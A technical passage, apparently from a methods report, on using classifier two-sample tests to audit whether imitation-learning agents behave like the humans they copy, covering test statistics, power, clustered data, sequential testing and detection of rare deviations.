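| Simulated, two recurrent networks | 65.1% and 71.1% |
| Control-line males | 78.2% |
| Simulated, linear model | 78.9% |
| Females | 83.3% |
| Avoiding-line males | 91.5% |

The comparisons between real flies provide a scale for interpreting the other numbers. The classifier could distinguish the best simulated males from real ones, but by its measure they were much more similar to courting males than real males of another line were.

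Two expert biologists did the same task by eye. Im and colleagues put their accuracy at about 67.5%, apparently on the real trajectories, while the results for the individual models range from 56.8% to 65.6%. The biologists did far better, at 78.1% to 95.3%, when the flies in a video were all real or all simulated. Some of those videos were longer, but length made only a slight difference. A video full of simulated flies provides more evidence than a single simulated fly, and also shows whether the flies react to each other normally.

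Real-versus-real controls did not always score near 50%. For avoiding males, a classifier using hand-designed features separated real flies in different videos with 75.9% accuracy, and one model's flies from real ones with 73.5%. Without the control, the second result would look like a clear detection. On raw trajectories, the control scored 54.1%, while flies from the three neural networks were separated from real ones with 55.8% to 57.3% accuracy. With only two test videos for this line, it's hard to tell whether such a small gap comes from the models or from ordinary variation between videos.

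In *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting*, Eyjolfsdottir and Branson (2026) built a more detailed imitator that also moves its legs. Each rollout starts with real behaviour. The model then controls the males, while the females follow their recorded paths. Simulated males extended a wing, as flies do in courtship, 7% of the time, compared with 6% for real males. They then trained classifiers on single frames, using either the fly's pose (its position and the arrangement of its body) or its velocities (how each part of the pose was changing).

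The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on its inputs. The main model divides some velocities into bins and picks a bin at random according to the predicted probabilities. A classifier given only one of these velocities was 52% to 53% accurate, close to chance. Given both wings together, it reached 63%, because the model draws each wing's movement separately, which makes the wings individually plausible but badly coordinated. A classifier given the whole pose reached about 65% over the first 64 simulated frames. One given all the velocities reached 92% within the first four frames, so errors that build up over a long rollout cannot be the main reason it could distinguish the samples.

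The pose test has a serious weakness: it can miss simulated flies that freeze. One of the other models did well on it although its flies mostly stood still, even when real flies walked through them. A simulated fly that freezes keeps the last pose of the real fly it started from. If the starting moments are a random sample of real frames, frozen flies have the same distribution of poses as real flies, and no classifier of single poses can do better than chance. A classifier given velocities can. If real flies move in half of all frames, for example, labelling every motionless frame as simulated gives 75% accuracy.

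The 92% may not entirely reflect behaviour. Most of it comes from velocities that the model predicts as a single typical value instead of drawing at random. Real velocities come from software that tracks body parts on video, which usually makes small errors that vary from frame to frame. The classifier may therefore have learned partly that simulated legs move too smoothly, which would be a difference in the recordings and not in the flies. Adding realistic tracking errors to the simulated flies would help settle this.

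Eyjolfsdottir and Branson pooled the real and simulated frames and used 80% for training and 20% for testing, apparently without keeping all of a fly's frames in the same set. If a real fly sits still for a hundred frames, a random split puts about eighty nearly identical poses in the training set and twenty in the test set. The pose includes the fly's location in the arena, so the classifier can get those twenty right by memorizing where the fly sat. This could have raised the 65% for poses, although the network was small and made only three passes through the data. The 92% for velocities is less likely to be inflated this way because velocities contain no location.

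Their real-versus-real control scored about 50%. That rules out a leak if the two halves of the real data contained different flies, because a classifier that recognized individual flies would have scored above 50%. If they split the frames at random, both halves contained every fly, and the control would have scored about 50% with or without the leak.

These design differences also prevent a comparison between the two studies. The best 2020 model was 62% detectable and the 2026 model was 92% detectable, but the older classifier's input did not include the legs.

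## Training the classifier and computing the result

Once the two samples are comparable, the auditor trains a classifier on part of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The harder part is deciding how far above 50% the accuracy must be to count as evidence that the samples differ, and whether accuracy is the best measure.

### The basic procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the standard version, the classifier two-sample test. Applied to an audit, it goes as follows:

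1. Label each demonstration 0 and each rollout 1, with equal numbers of both.
2. Pool the episodes, shuffle them, and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any episode, it outputs a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the episode is a rollout.
4. Score the held-out episodes in the test set, and label an episode as a rollout if its score is above 0.5. The share of correct labels is the held-out accuracy.
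5. Calculate the p-value of this accuracy under the null hypothesis, P = Q. Report a difference if it is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

The shuffle in step 2 should keep each person's episodes together, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the audit finds a difference, the auditor can use the scores to find the episodes that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, then watch them to see whether it is detecting a behaviour or an artefact of the recording.

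The statistician Jerome Friedman had proposed a different version in 2003. As Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, his method trains the classifier on all the episodes and then scores those same episodes. An ordinary test for single numbers, such as the Mann–Whitney test, then compares the scores of the two groups. Because the classifier has already seen the labels, the scores will differ between the groups even if P = Q, so the auditor has to repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to find out how large a difference to expect. A large neural network can often memorise shuffled labels as easily as real ones, and the test then has no power. Testing on held-out episodes avoids this problem but leaves fewer episodes for training.

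### What chance looks like

If P = Q, an episode contains no information about its label, and each guess about a held-out episode is a coin flip. With n independent held-out episodes, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Its standard deviation is therefore 1/(2√n), and the auditor can measure how far the result is from chance with

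z = (accuracy − 1/2) × 2√n.

Suppose the classifier labels 1,060 of 2,000 held-out episodes correctly. Its accuracy is 0.53, and the standard deviation of accuracy under the null hypothesis is about 0.011, so z is about 2.7 and the p-value is about 0.004. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would report a difference.

The auditor can also use a permutation test, shuffling the labels to measure directly what accuracy to expect by chance, as when combining several classifiers. Kim and colleagues describe two kinds. In a full permutation, the auditor shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time. In a half-permutation, the auditor keeps the original classifier and shuffles only the test labels. In both, the auditor reports a difference if the original accuracy is higher than about 95% of the accuracies obtained with shuffled labels. Both keep the false-alarm rate at or below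 its target even in small samples, where the normal approximation may be poor.

The half-permutation takes much less computation, since it trains only one classifier. Kim and colleagues expect the full permutation to have somewhat more power. In an earlier draft of their paper, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) also point out that the half-permutation tests whether this particular classifier does better than chance, while the full permutation tests whether this way of training a classifier can produce one that does.

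### When episodes come from the same people

The variance of 1/(4n) assumes that the n guesses are independent, which they rarely are with human data. If the classifier recognises one of a cautious driver's journeys as human, it will probably recognise the others too, even if it saw none of them in training.

Suppose the 2,000 held-out episodes come from twenty people and twenty simulated people, with 50 episodes each. Suppose also that whether the classifier is right about one episode has a correlation of 0.1 with whether it is right about another from the same person. The variance of the accuracy is then larger by a factor called the design effect:

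design effect = 1 + (episodes per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

The 2,000 episodes contain as much information as about 340 independent ones (2,000/5.9). The accuracy is still 0.53, but z falls to 1.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.13, so the apparent detection could easily be due to chance.

If the imitator's rollouts were all independent and only the human episodes came in groups, the p-value would be about 0.07. More episodes from the same people would hardly help. If episodes from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 50 of them give about as much information as 8.5 independent episodes, and 500 give as much as 9.8, so an auditor with money for more demonstrations should recruit new people.

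The auditor won't know the correlation beforehand but can estimate it from the held-out results. Alternatively, the auditor can use a permutation test that shuffles the labels person by person, which doesn't require knowing the correlation.

### What accuracy measures

The accuracy of the best possible classifier depends only on the total variation distance between the two distributions. Let A be the set of episodes that a classifier labels as human. Half of the episodes are demonstrations, and the classifier is right about a share P(A) of them. The other half are rollouts, and it is right about a share 1 − Q(A). Its accuracy is therefore

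½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The best classifier chooses A to make P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, by labelling an episode as human whenever it is more probable under P than under Q. The largest possible value of this difference is the total variation distance, so

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

The robot that nearly copies the block-stacking human is at a distance of 0.05 from the human, so even the best possible classifier would be only 52.5% accurate. That is nearly useless for telling whether a single episode came from the robot or the human, but over enough episodes it is enough to show that the two differ.

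A real classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so its true accuracy sets a lower limit on the distance. If the true accuracy is 0.53, the distance is at least 0.06. In the example with 2,000 independent episodes, 0.53 is only an estimate, and the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 0.512, in which case the distance would be at least 0.02. The accuracy doesn't set an upper limit, because a weak classifier can score 0.5 at any distance.

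Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, define a distance between P and Q that depends on the type of classifier used. It is the largest amount by which any classifier of that type can exceed 50% accuracy. If the type includes the best possible classifier, this distance is half the total variation distance. Otherwise it is usually smaller, and it can be zero even when the distributions are far apart. In the signal-and-turn example, it is zero for classifiers that see one action at a time.

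### Power, and how to split the data

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power:

power ≈ Φ( (δ√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − δ²) ).

Here δ is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, n is the number of held-out episodes, and α is the false-alarm rate. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is 1.645 when α is 5%. At that rate, the test reports a difference when the measured accuracy is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 1/2. The formula follows from this threshold and the distribution of the measured accuracy, which is approximately normal around the true accuracy with variance (¼ − δ²)/n.

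| True accuracy | Power with 500 held-out episodes | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 12% | 23% | 56% |
| 0.53 | 38% | 85% | over 99% |
| 0.55 | 72% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are for independent episodes. If δ is half as large, the auditor needs about four times as many episodes for the same power. If the episodes come in groups, n should be the effective number, which was 340 rather than 2,000 in the example above.

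The formula also shows why it is hard to decide how to split the data. A larger training set usually produces a better classifier, and so a larger δ, but leaves fewer episodes for testing. More flexible classifiers can detect more complicated differences but need more training data. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a network with one layer of twenty units did well, and more flexible classifiers did not do significantly better. But most of their datasets were simple, and a classifier of driving videos would need to be much larger.

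Kim and colleagues prove that an even split between training and test data gives the most power when the two samples come from normal distributions that differ only in their means and the classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which separates them with a flat boundary. In a simulation with 200 examples per group and 200 measurements per example, the power was 71.5% with half of the data for training, 43.7% with a tenth, and 30.1% with nine-tenths. Nobody has proved a similar result for neural networks. An even split is a reasonable default, but holding out only 10% or 20% of the data for testing, as is common in machine learning, can lose a lot of power.

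### Accuracy, ranks or log-odds

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the classifier is. Suppose the classifier gives two demonstrations scores of 0.45 and 0.05. Both are below 0.5, so each counts as one correct label, though the score of 0.05 is much stronger evidence.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If every score is between 0.6 and 0.9, the classifier labels everything as a rollout and is 50% accurate, even if every rollout scores higher than every demonstration. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen demonstration, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The auditor estimates it by comparing every held-out rollout with every held-out demonstration, which amounts to a Mann–Whitney test on the scores.

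Total variation distance constrains AUC less tightly than it constrains accuracy. The best possible classifier's AUC exceeds 0.5 by at least half the distance and at most the whole distance. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, quote these bounds with constants half as large, which is consistent with defining the distance on a scale from 0 to 2. For the near-copy, the best AUC is 0.526, close to the lower bound of 0.525.

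A third option is to average the log-odds. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, start from Bayes' theorem. If the samples are equal in size and the classifier's scores are exactly right, then for an episode x with score s,

(1 − s)/s = P(x)/Q(x).

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the episode is under P than under Q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if P and Q are known and the false-alarm rate is fixed, no test has more power than one that uses this ratio. Cai and colleagues therefore average log((1 − s)/s) over the demonstrations and use a permutation test to decide whether the average is unusually large. The demonstration scored 0.45 contributes 0.20 to the average, and the one scored 0.05 contributes 2.94.

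They also prove that the test is as powerful as any other in very large samples, but only if the classifier's error shrinks to zero for every possible episode at once, which they call "somewhat strong and artificial". Their proof sketch also assumes that two quantities that get closer and closer eventually become equal, which does not follow. The theorem is a good reason to use log-odds, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will be this powerful. In practice, one overconfident score can dominate the average, since a score of exactly 0 or 1 makes the log-odds infinite.

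In simulations on normal distributions with 100 measurements per example, Cai and colleagues found that every accuracy-based test had less power than the log-odds test with the same type of classifier. They also report that they could always find a classifier that made the log-odds test outperform all the others. An auditor could not rely on that, because choosing the classifier after seeing the results would produce false alarms.

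Kim and colleagues calculate how much power a test loses by using accuracy, for the normal distributions with different means described above, when the number of measurements grows in proportion to the sample size. They compare the accuracy test with Hotelling's test, a standard test for a difference in means and the best possible one in this setting when the correlations between measurements are known. The accuracy test has a relative efficiency of at most 1/√π, or about 0.564, so it needs at least 1.77 times as much data for the same power, which means about 1,770 episodes for an audit that could have used 1,000. The 2016 draft covered known correlations and conjectured that the results would extend to unknown ones. The later version proves this for some simple classifiers, with the same loss compared with the matching tests of means. It also shows that accuracy does relatively better when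 extreme values are more common.

A loss of this size may be worth accepting, because Hotelling's test detects only differences in means, and an auditor seldom knows what kind of difference to expect. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when the data are complex or abundant and the difference isn't easy to specify. Their figure doesn't apply to every kind of difference, though. Accuracy can lose far more when an imitator deviates only rarely, because the noise from guesses about ordinary episodes then obscures the few revealing ones.

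In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) compared 36 existing methods on datasets with up to 50 variables and 1,000 observations. Most other comparisons of such tests come from researchers who are proposing a new one. They propose combinations of four to six methods, chosen so that at least one is almost as good as the best method in 90% to 95% of the scenarios. This suggests using more than one statistic, with a correction for multiple tests. If the auditor wants only one, AUC is a safer choice than accuracy for the test itself. The report should still give the accuracy, because it is exactly related to total variation distance.

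### Using every episode for both training and testing

Cross-fitting recovers some of the data lost to splitting. The auditor divides the episodes into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and tests it on the fifth, so no classifier scores an episode it trained on. The auditor repeats this with a new classifier until each part has been the test set once, then averages the five results.

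The hard part is working out how much the average AUC would vary by chance. Any two of the five classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not independent, and the formula for a single test set may not apply. Chen and Lei prove that the average AUC is still approximately normal if the training method is stable, which means roughly that replacing one training example changes the scores by much less than 1/√n. Many simple methods satisfy this condition, but it is hard to check for a large neural network. An auditor who doubts that the method is stable can instead run a permutation test on the whole cross-fitting procedure. With five parts and 200 shuffles, that means training 1,000 extra classifiers.

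Chen and Lei's problem is very close to an audit. They test whether a model that predicts the probability of each label matches the process that produced the real labels. For each real example, they keep the input and draw a new label from the model, then train a classifier to tell the real pairs of input and label from the generated ones. If the input is a traffic situation and the label is a driver's choice to brake, steer or continue, the model is an imitator, and it makes every choice in a situation that a human faced. Each real example shares its input with a generated one, which their proof allows as long as both stay in the same part of the data. The proof doesn't cover long rollouts, in which the imitator's first choice affects what it faces next.

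### When demonstrations are scarce

Rollouts usually cost much less than human episodes, so an auditor may have 100 demonstrations and 19,900 rollouts. Ordinary accuracy is then meaningless, because a classifier that labels everything as a rollout is right 99.5% of the time. The usual remedy is to measure the accuracy on demonstrations and on rollouts separately and average the two. If these accuracies are a and b, on n and m held-out episodes, then

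z = (½(a + b) − ½) / √( ¼ [ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m ] ).

This fixes the measurement but not the training. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, point out that a classifier trained on such unequal samples can do well in training by favouring the larger one, and so may never learn the differences that the test needs. They simulated samples from a single distribution, with 100 examples in the smaller sample and a target false-alarm rate of 5%:

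| Size of larger sample | Ordinary test | Test with extra weight on the smaller sample | Zhou and Yu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 1,900 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 19,900 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |

A false-alarm rate of zero is a problem here because it means that the test almost never detects differences, even real ones. When the two distributions did differ, the ordinary test could lose power as the larger sample grew, so a developer could make an imitator more likely to pass an audit by supplying more rollouts.

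Zhou and Yu's test divides the larger sample's training half into blocks, each about the size of the smaller sample's training half. It trains one classifier per block, using that block and the same training examples from the smaller sample each time, and tests every classifier on the same held-out data. It then merges the p-values with a rule that allows for their dependence. Next, it swaps the training and test halves and repeats the procedure, which gives a second merged p-value. The final p-value is three times the smaller of the two or 1.5 times the larger, whichever is less. If the two were 0.01 and 0.20, the final p-value would be 0.03.

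In Zhou and Yu's simulations, the method had substantially more power than the ordinary and weighted tests across a wide range of settings, especially when the samples were very unequal in size. It produced slightly too many false alarms in the most extreme case (see the table). It also needs a lot of computing, since 100 demonstrations and 19,900 rollouts require 398 classifiers. For neural networks, they suggest training most of the network once for each half and retraining only its last layer for each block.

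But extra rollouts can't make up for a shortage of people. Under the null hypothesis, testing a given classifier on 50 demonstrations and an unlimited number of rollouts is only as precise as testing it on 100 of each.

### Looking at the results more than once

Everything so far assumes that the auditor fixes the number of episodes in advance. If the auditor instead tests after 200 episodes and collects more when the result is unclear, each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who applies the same 5% standard after every new episode, and never stops collecting, is certain to report a difference eventually, even if P = Q.

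Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by turning the test into a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. In each round, a fair coin flip determines whether the next episode is a demonstration or a rollout, and the classifier predicts which it is. The auditor stakes a fraction λ of the money on the prediction, so the total is multiplied by 1 + λ if the prediction is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong. The classifier is then trained on the episode before the next round.

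If P = Q, the game is fair and no strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every bet, stop at any time, and report a difference as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The total is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

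If the auditor stakes 6% of the total each time and the classifier labels 1,060 of 2,000 independent episodes correctly, as before, the total ends at 1.06¹⁰⁶⁰ × 0.94⁹⁴⁰, or about 37, which is enough to report a difference. This total is an e-value, and dividing 1 by it gives a valid p-value of about 0.027. The fixed-size test gave 0.004 for the same data. The p-value is larger here because this test allows the auditor to stop early.

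The final total depends heavily on the size of the stake. An auditor who staked 20% each time would have ended with less than a ten-millionth of a unit. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore adjust the stake after each bet according to how well the classifier has done so far. They also describe a version that bets more when the classifier's guess is more confident, so an episode with a score of 0.51 hardly affects the total.

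In *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022) use batches instead of single episodes. They train a classifier on all the earlier batches, then divide the probability it gives to the new batch's labels by the probability the best constant guess gives them. This ratio is the batch's e-value, and the running product of the e-values measures the total evidence. In their experiments, the test reached full power with less data than standard classifier tests, and its false-alarm rate was well below the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test in effect relies entirely on the classifier's probabilities, so it needs stronger assumptions about how good the classifier is.

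When one person contributes several episodes, the auditor should place a single bet on that person, using the average of the classifier's guesses about their episodes. Suppose a driver contributes 50 journeys and the auditor bets on each separately. If the classifier learns that the first journey was human, it can recognise the driver and win the next 49 bets even if the imitator is perfect. If the auditor instead makes all 50 guesses before revealing any label, the bets will tend to win or lose together, and multiplying their returns will no longer be a fair game.

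## How many episodes it takes to find a rare deviation

An imitator can behave exactly like a human almost all the time and still do something inhuman once in a thousand episodes. Held-out accuracy is a very poor way to detect this. The usual model of such an imitator is a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εG.

P and Q are the human and imitator distributions, as before. An imitator episode comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from G, the distribution of deviant episodes, with probability ε, which is the deviation rate. The total variation distance between P and Q is therefore ε times the distance between P and G, so it is at most ε.

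Particle physicists use the same equation when they search for unknown particles, as *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains. In these searches, P is the background of known physics and G is a new signal. Much of what statisticians know about finding rare deviations comes from this area of physics.

### One rollout in a thousand

Suppose the block-stacking robot copies the human perfectly, except that in one rollout out of 1,000 it throws a block across the room, which no human ever does. Then ε = 0.001, G doesn't overlap with P, and the best possible accuracy is 0.5005. By the earlier power formula, an accuracy test needs about 6.2 million held-out episodes for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

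An accuracy test needs 6.2 million episodes to find this deviation, though anyone watching would notice it much sooner. Half of the episodes are rollouts, in which the robot throws a block about 3,100 times, while the human never does. The test needs so many episodes because it has to detect those throws from the total number of correct guesses, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,240.

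A better test counts only the episodes that the classifier flags as the imitator's, which in this case are the throws. If P = Q and the samples are equal in size, a flagged episode is equally likely to come from either side. The chance that five flagged episodes all come from the imitator is then (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. For four it is about 6%, which is too high to report a difference. The auditor can therefore report one after five flagged rollouts and no flagged demonstrations. To have an 80% chance of at least five throws, the auditor needs enough rollouts to expect 6.7 throws, or about 6,700 held-out episodes from each side.

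The number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε when the auditor counts hits, but as 1/ε² when the auditor measures accuracy. For a deviation that occurs once in a million rollouts, counting takes 6.7 million episodes from each side, while the accuracy test takes about 6 trillion in total. Both figures assume independent episodes. Five throws in rollouts that started from the same situation would be weaker evidence than five throws in independent rollouts.

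### Why demonstrations run out first

Extra rollouts are usually easy to generate, but when they outnumber the demonstrations, a run of flagged rollouts is weaker evidence of a deviation. With ten rollouts for every demonstration, a flagged episode comes from the imitator with probability 10/11 under the null hypothesis. The auditor then needs 32 flagged rollouts and no flagged demonstrations, because 32 is the smallest n for which (10/11)ⁿ is below 5%.

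| Rollouts per demonstration | Hits needed against none | Rollouts needed | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 32 | 37,000 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 302 | 317,000 | 3,200 |

The last column never falls much below 3,000. Extra rollouts give a more precise estimate of how often the imitator throws blocks, but only demonstrations can show that humans do it less often. If a human threw a block once in a thousand episodes, a sample of 1,000 demonstrations would have a 37% chance of containing no throws, regardless of the number of rollouts.

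Cancer researchers face the same problem when they look for molecules that occur only in tumours. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* (a study of liver cancer) examined splice junctions, the points where segments of RNA are joined, that were missing from a reference set of normal tissue. A junction that is rare even in tumours can be expected to be missing from a small reference set even if normal tissue contains it. After the researchers allowed for this, the number of candidates whose absence from normal tissue was supported fell from 981 to 8 under one criterion.

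### The rule of three

The figure of 3,000 is an example of the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in n trials, and setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends being able to choose the confidence level when a study is small.

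Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first described in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it. The paper also warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so seeing no throws in 3,000 rollouts doesn't suggest that the robot throws a block once in a thousand.

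This use of the rule requires no demonstrations, because the reviewer already knows that humans don't throw blocks, but it assumes that the reviewer would have recognised a throw. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that if no one in a large sample reports a burglary, burglaries must be rare, provided that people report truthfully. If a reviewer or classifier recognises only a share s of the deviations, the limit rises to 3/(sn). With s = 0.5, 3,000 clean rollouts limit the deviation rate to one in 500, and if s could be zero, they set no limit.

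### Classifiers that flag very little

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, give a formula that explains the gap between 6,700 and several million. Let S be the set of episodes that a classifier flags. Two quantities determine how useful S is:

sep = |P(S) − Q(S)|

τ = min{ P(S)(1 − P(S)), Q(S)(1 − Q(S)) }

The separation, sep, is the difference between the shares of human and imitator episodes that the classifier flags. The size, τ, measures how much those shares vary by chance. τ is close to zero if the classifier flags almost no episodes or almost all of them, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 if the classifier flags half.

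The test compares the flagged shares in n held-out episodes from each side. Their Lemma 1 states that, with a suitable threshold, the false-alarm rate and the probability of missing the difference are both at most η if

n ≥ c × (log(1/η) / sep) × (1 + τ/sep),

where c is a constant that is the same for all distributions. If τ is much smaller than sep, the last factor is about 1 and n grows as 1/sep. If τ is much larger, n grows as τ/sep².

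A classifier that flags only throws has a separation of 0.001 and a size of 0, so n is proportional to 1/0.001, or 1,000. If the classifier also flags half of the ordinary episodes, its separation falls to 0.0005, its size rises to 1/4, and n becomes proportional to about a million.

A classifier trained for accuracy can easily end up like this. The correct score for an ordinary episode is 0.49975, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so tiny training errors will push the scores of many ordinary episodes over the threshold. The following table shows the effect of wrongly flagging ordinary episodes if the classifier still flags every throw.

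| Share of human episodes flagged | Held-out episodes needed from each side |
|---|---|
| None | 6,700 |
| 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 1% | 130,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 12 million |

Gerber and colleagues prove that a balanced classifier, which is right equally often about both samples, can always achieve at least half of the best possible advantage over chance. Requiring balance can still multiply the number of episodes needed a thousandfold. They also found that tests using only the classifier's yes-or-no labels can match the best possible tests, up to a constant factor, in the worst case for several broad families of distributions. For some of these families, the classifier has to be highly imbalanced to do this. They had expected label-based tests to waste information by ignoring the classifier's scores. They recommend training the classifier for the power of the eventual test rather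 than for accuracy.

### Deviations that resemble human behaviour

Throwing a block is easy to recognise. Suppose instead that the robot deliberately knocks over the pile in one episode out of 1,000, and the recording shows only that the pile collapsed. The human's pile collapses by accident in 5% of episodes, so the robot's collapses in 5.095%. Even a perfect classifier can't tell a deliberate collapse from an accidental one in these recordings, so the auditor needs about 650,000 episodes each from the human and the robot to detect the difference in collapse rates.

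What matters now is how much more common the deviant episodes are under G than under P. The chi-square divergence measures this:

χ² = the average over human episodes x of (G(x)/P(x) − 1)².

If the deviation always takes the form of something that humans do with probability h, then χ² = 1/h − 1, which is 19 for the collapses. Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests*, expand the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for small ε. The expansion has a term in ε and a term in ε². If there is no deviation, the first averages zero and the second averages −½nε²χ². The evidence therefore grows with nε²χ², and for 80% power the auditor needs about

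n = 12.4 / (ε²χ²)

episodes from each side. Halving the deviation rate quadruples the number of episodes, as it does in an accuracy test, but this time no better way of counting can avoid it.

The formula fails when χ² is very large. Suppose each episode has a single score, such as the time taken, scaled so that human scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deviant scores are 3 higher on average. Then χ² is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100, and the formula gives a sample size of only 1,500 episodes from each side. But 1,500 rollouts contain only 1.5 deviations on average. Most of the 8,100 comes from scores near 6, which will almost never appear in a sample of that size. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, therefore uses a truncated χ² that leaves out scores too high to occur in the sample. If nε² times this truncated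 divergence tends to zero, no test can succeed.

The same criterion covers both throws and collapses. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q, which is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all episodes x. Cai and Wu (2012) explain in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that, when the human distribution is known, some test succeeds in large samples if this distance is much larger than 1/n, and every test fails if it is much smaller. The distance is about ε for throws and about ε²χ²/4 for deviations that overlap heavily with human behaviour, so the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε in the first case and 1/ε² in the second.

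### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied normal scores in more detail. They write the deviation rate as ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the average increase in a deviant score as μ = √(2r log n). A larger β means rarer deviations, and a larger r means more obvious ones. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if r is above the following boundary and impossible if it is below:

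- β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

The next table applies this to a deviation rate of one in 1,000. The last column is for a test that uses only the highest score in the sample.

| Rollouts | Expected deviations | Smallest detectable shift μ | With the highest score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

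With up to 10,000 rollouts, a test that uses only the most extreme score is as good as any other. With more rollouts, there are enough deviations to produce a noticeable surplus of moderately unusual scores, which that test misses. These are limits for very large samples, and real audits need larger shifts. At 100,000 rollouts, the chi-square formula for a known human distribution suggests that 80% power requires a shift of about 2.0, not 1.5.

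### Higher criticism

An auditor who doesn't know ε or μ also doesn't know which significance level to check for the surplus. Higher criticism doesn't require choosing one. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young researcher who is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin repeat this at every significance level up to some maximum and take the largest value.

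In an audit with a known human distribution, each rollout's p-value is the probability that a human episode would have a score at least as high. The auditor sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

HC = max over i of √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √( p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) ).

Suppose that, out of 10,000 rollouts, 15 more than expected have very high scores. If 5% of human episodes exceed the threshold, the expected count above it is 500 with a standard deviation of 22, so a surplus of 15 is only about 0.7 standard deviations. If 0.1% exceed it, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the same surplus is 4.7 standard deviations.

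Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the values that HC reaches by chance. The smallest p-values make the basic version erratic, so Donoho and Jin often recommend ignoring any below 1/N. This lowers the 5% critical value for a sample of 5,000 from 4.73 to 3.22, and the new value hardly changes with the sample size. They also simulated samples of a million scores with a deviation rate of one in 1,000 and a shift of 2, which HC clearly separated from samples without deviations.

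In that simulation, the deviations are easiest to detect at scores higher than the ones they most often produce. About 22,750 ordinary scores exceed 2, and the deviations add 477, or 3.2 standard deviations of the ordinary count. Raising the threshold to 3.5 excludes most of the deviations but an even larger share of the ordinary scores. Only about 233 ordinary scores remain, and the deviations add 67, or 4.4 standard deviations. In Donoho and Jin's 2004 theory, the most informative threshold is 2μ when r is below 1/4.

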